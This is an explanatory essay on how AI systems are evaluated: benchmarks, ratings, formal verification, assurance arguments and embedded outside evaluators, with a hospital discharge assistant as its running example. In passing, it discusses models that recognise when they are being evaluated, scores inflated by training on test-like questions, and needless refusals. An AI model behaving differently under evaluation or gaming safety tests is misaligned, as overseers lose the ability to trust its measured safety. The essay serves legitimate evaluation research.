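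In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which announced the draft, accepts that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective but recommends them when time, expertise or money is short. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) adds that automatic grading can handle many results and treats different models consistently. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST considers benchmarks less suitable for subjective tasks and for tasks where a person works with the system. In the draft, NIST also asks evaluators to say whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it. People still choose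 the tasks and write the answer key, but because they do this before the test, readers of the score can easily forget that human judgment affects it.

A high benchmark score doesn't establish that a system is reliable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports, from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, that an agent often succeeds at a task on one run and fails at it on the next. Suppose a hospital tests two booking agents, and each succeeds 70% of the time. One always fails on the same 30 tasks out of 100, so the hospital can give those tasks to staff. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any task. If it tried each task five times, it would succeed every time on only about 17 of the 100, and the hospital couldn't know in advance which bookings to check. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to repeat each task and report how severe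 the failures are. They found that reliability barely improved between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily, though newer models may have changed this.

NIST's broadest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation tests the system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the discharge assistant, an Event might be a week in which patients use their letters at home, a Tool might be a questionnaire, and a Block might cover patients' understanding. Human judgment matters most at the beginning, when the organisation sets its objectives, and at the end, when it interprets the results.

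In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests in NIST's draft framework. Marks has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The draft also warns about Goodhart's law and recommends combining several methods, including real-world tests.

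This flexibility also lets an organisation avoid difficult questions. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), a workshop record, gives an example from New York City, which requires audits of hiring software for bias by race, ethnicity or sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when advocates asked why the law didn't cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said at the same workshop that people usually measure what is easy instead of what matters most. Ratings are among the easiest things for a hospital to collect, so a hospital that designs its own assessment could easily give them too much weight.

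### What each method can answer

| Method | Question it answers | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings | Which output do these people like better? | Raters can see what matters and have a real preference | People approve of errors they can't see, or of flattery |
| Expert review | Does this output meet a professional standard? | Experts have the facts, enough time and an agreed standard | Experts disagree, or all overlook the same kind of fault |
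| Automated benchmarks | How well does the system do on these tasks? | The tasks resemble real use and the answer key is right | Developers train for the test, or real use differs from it |
| Formal verification | Does the system meet this specification in every case the proof covers? | The specification and the description of the world are right | The proof is correct but the harm falls outside it |
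| Inspection of a model's internals | What is the model representing or computing? | Researchers read the internal signals correctly | A method that works on known faults misses new ones |
| Outside evaluators | Do the developer's claims survive independent scrutiny? | Evaluators have skill, access and freedom to report | They depend on the developer for money or information |

Outside evaluators mostly use the other methods in the table, but they, rather than the developer, choose the tests and report the results.

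Ratings are the best evidence available for some questions, such as whether a bereaved family finds the hospital's letter cold, which neither a benchmark nor a proof can establish. They are among the worst evidence about hidden errors. Inspecting a model's internals could help find these errors, since it doesn't depend on what raters can see, but the tool that Wen and colleagues tried was of little use on errors from ordinary RLHF.

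The results of one method can also inform another. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told the National Academies workshop that user feedback provides useful individual cases, although unusual problems can get lost when there is a lot of it. Developers can run automated tests after every small change, so once a patient has complained about a missing second page, the hospital can add a check for that fault and run it on every later version. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University wanted domain experts involved even earlier, to help define success before anyone builds the tool. A nurse might point out that a letter succeeds if it prevents an unnecessary return to hospital, which a developer measuring readability could easily miss.

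Every method in the table relies on assumptions, and some are hard to notice. Evaluators often test for a dangerous ability by using an easier task as a proxy. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that failure on the proxy is reassuring only if a system must be able to do the easier task in order to do the dangerous one. Suppose the discharge assistant refuses every request to list the hospital's patients, and the tester concludes that it can't leak records. The assistant might still put one patient's results in another's letter, which would leak a record without listing any patients.

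### The case for formal verification

A test samples some of the situations a system might meet, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all the situations within a stated description. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make an ambitious case for it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose building AI systems with three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
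- a **safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof might set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the main alternatives can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems in critical roles. The difficulty of testing for very rare failures supports their argument. So does the evidence that people approve of convincing errors, because how well a system writes doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

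The hospital could use the idea on a small scale. A simple program could compare the list of doses in each letter with the medical record and block the letter if any differ. Someone could prove that this program never releases a letter with a mismatched dose in the list, whichever language model wrote it. That proof would give a stronger guarantee than three million clean letters would.

People still have to validate the specification and the world model. If the record gives the wrong dose, a letter that copies it will pass. So will a letter that lists 5 mg correctly and then suggests a second tablet if the pain returns, unless the specification covers such advice. The world model might also omit patients who have the same drug at home under another brand name and take both. The hospital would learn of these problems from pharmacists, field tests and complaints, so even with formal verification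 it needs human judgment to decide whether it has proved the right thing.

Unlike a patient's five-star rating of a letter, formal verification requires developers to write down their assumptions, so a pharmacist can read the specification and object. This is an advantage, although few pharmacists could check a mathematical description of everything that happens to a patient after discharge.

NIST's 2025 outline on AI testing says that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". It says that evaluators will often rely on probabilistic findings and that some requirements can't be stated precisely enough to verify. This doesn't rule out verifying the dose checker, which is a small program around the model. Better tools for writing proofs may let developers verify more, but they won't settle what counts as a clear or kind letter.

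### An assurance argument for the discharge assistant

A hospital that uses several methods needs some way to put the results together. An assurance argument is a structured case that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions that support it. For the discharge assistant, the top claim might be:

*For the next six months, on two surgical wards, letters from version 3 of the assistant will expose patients to no more risk of serious harm than ordinary letters do.*

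The hospital could support it with four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Role of patients' ratings | Role of clinicians' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Serious errors are no more common than in ordinary letters | Pharmacists compare random samples of both kinds of letter with the records | None | Decides which letters are faulty |
| B. Patients can act on the letters at least as well | A randomised trial records what patients do in the following week | Show which passages people find confusing | Decides what patients need to know |
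| C. The assistant doesn't give dangerous advice when people use it in unplanned ways | Red teaming and scripted questions about new symptoms | None | Judges whether the advice was dangerous |
| D. The hospital will notice and correct failures quickly | Drills with planted errors, and checks of random letters after release | A sudden fall prompts an investigation | Investigates complaints and can stop the system |

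Patients' ratings aren't evidence for A or C because patients can't see most of the relevant errors. If the average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.8, B would become slightly more plausible, but the rest of the argument wouldn't change. A fall from 4.2 to 2.5 would matter more because it might mean that patients couldn't follow the letters at all.

Clinicians' review can serve as evidence or as a safeguard, and the hospital has to distinguish the two. Rehman and colleagues want a clinician to check every letter before it goes out, which makes the clinician part of the system. If the assistant makes a serious error in 1% of 20,000 letters a year and the clinician catches 60% of those errors, 80 letters (0.4%) still reach patients with a serious error. The clinician has signed all 80, so the signature can't serve as evidence that a letter is correct. Someone else has to check a sample of the signed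 letters.

The top claim is less certain than any of its sub-claims. If each of the four sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true could be as low as 80%. The list may also be incomplete. For example, nurses who expect patients to read a good letter might spend less time talking to them, and none of the sub-claims covers that.

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to assess the danger from misalignment, which means models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. One claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, addresses the problem of an incomplete list. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

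The report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". The four sub-claims supporting this conclusion use only the weaker terms "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose 200 of the hospital's 20,000 letters a year contain a serious error. A pharmacist and an AI grader each compare every letter with the record, and each misses 40 of the 200. If they miss errors independently, only about 8 faulty letters will get past both.

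But suppose that 30 of the errors come from records that are out of date, because a family doctor has since changed the patient's medicines. Neither check can find these errors by looking at the record. Each check misses all 30 of them and 10 of the other 170, which still makes 40 each. About 31 faulty letters now get past both:

| Checks | Faulty letters that pass |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 40 |
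| Pharmacist and AI grader, missing errors independently | 8 |
| Pharmacist and AI grader, both relying on the record | 31 |
| The same, plus a third check as good as the others that relies on the record | 30 |
| The same two, plus a call to the family doctor that catches half of all errors | 15 |

The phone call is the worst check when used alone, because it misses 100 of the 200 errors, but it still helps far more than another careful reading of the same record.

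The hospital can't detect this blind spot by comparing what the two checks found. Each check finds 160 errors, and about 151 of them are the same. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 170. Together the checks have found about 169, so the hospital would conclude that it had missed one error when it had missed 31. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the checks are independent, and these two tend to miss the same errors.

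Patients and doctors can also share a blind spot, such as a preference for fluent letters. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind recommended at the National Academies workshop that evaluators confirm findings with a wide range of methods. A hospital choosing another method should ask which errors the new method could find that the existing ones can't.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

*Building strong safety evaluations*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of whether models behave safely. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

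Anthropic distinguishes these tests from tests of ability. These safety tests measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Some test cases are harmful requests, and others are harmless requests where a bad answer would be dangerous, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The discharge assistant will mostly receive the second kind, so a test made up of malicious requests would be a poor measure of its safety.

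A test also has to penalise unhelpful caution. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers who study users' wellbeing to define passes and fails precisely, and to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. Suppose the assistant is asked 100 reasonable questions, gives harmful advice twice and needlessly refuses 30 times. Its failure rate is 2% if only harm counts and 32% if refusals count too. The hospital should report both numbers, since harmful advice is usually much more serious than a needless refusal.

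Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. This description works for a single answer but doesn't cover other parts of the hospital's argument, such as how quickly staff would notice a failure.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In Batalis's example, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment suppresses the protein's production, but the cells might instead be breaking it down faster. Likewise, a model may score better on a safety evaluation only because its developer trained it on similar questions.

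### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Since the developer usually builds the tests and reports the scores, outside review also helps. Until recently, outside reviewers often saw only what a company chose to show them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument using only the report itself. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed only minor points after hearing from Anthropic and kept its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can check whether an argument follows from the evidence described, but not whether the description is accurate or what the company left out.

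Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions about the risks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

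Assessors who work inside a company can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes. They could notice, for example, that a company ran a safety test five times and reported only the best result, which a reviewer with only the final report could not know.

The evaluators' independence is less certain. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but that company still grants them access. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture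 also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it a reason to want models judged fit for use, although its clients would suffer if it approved a bad one.

Assessors who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions, even if nobody pressures them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' science as well as their independence. Even fully independent assessors could reach the wrong conclusion if their tests are poor.

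Access is useful only if evaluators can turn it into evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers, and publish the results. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings in their decisions. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from more of this work, but its proposal would make the work easier to judge. For example, an evaluator can use a company's records to check whether it investigates every report of a wrong dose within two days, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the company takes safety seriously.

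OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Even excellent evidence of this kind would leave a gap for the hospital. NIST notes that a model's developer is unlikely to know how other companies and their customers will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical knowledge. An assessor inside the AI company might find a dangerous flaw that no pharmacist could detect, but would probably never see any of the hospital's discharge letters.
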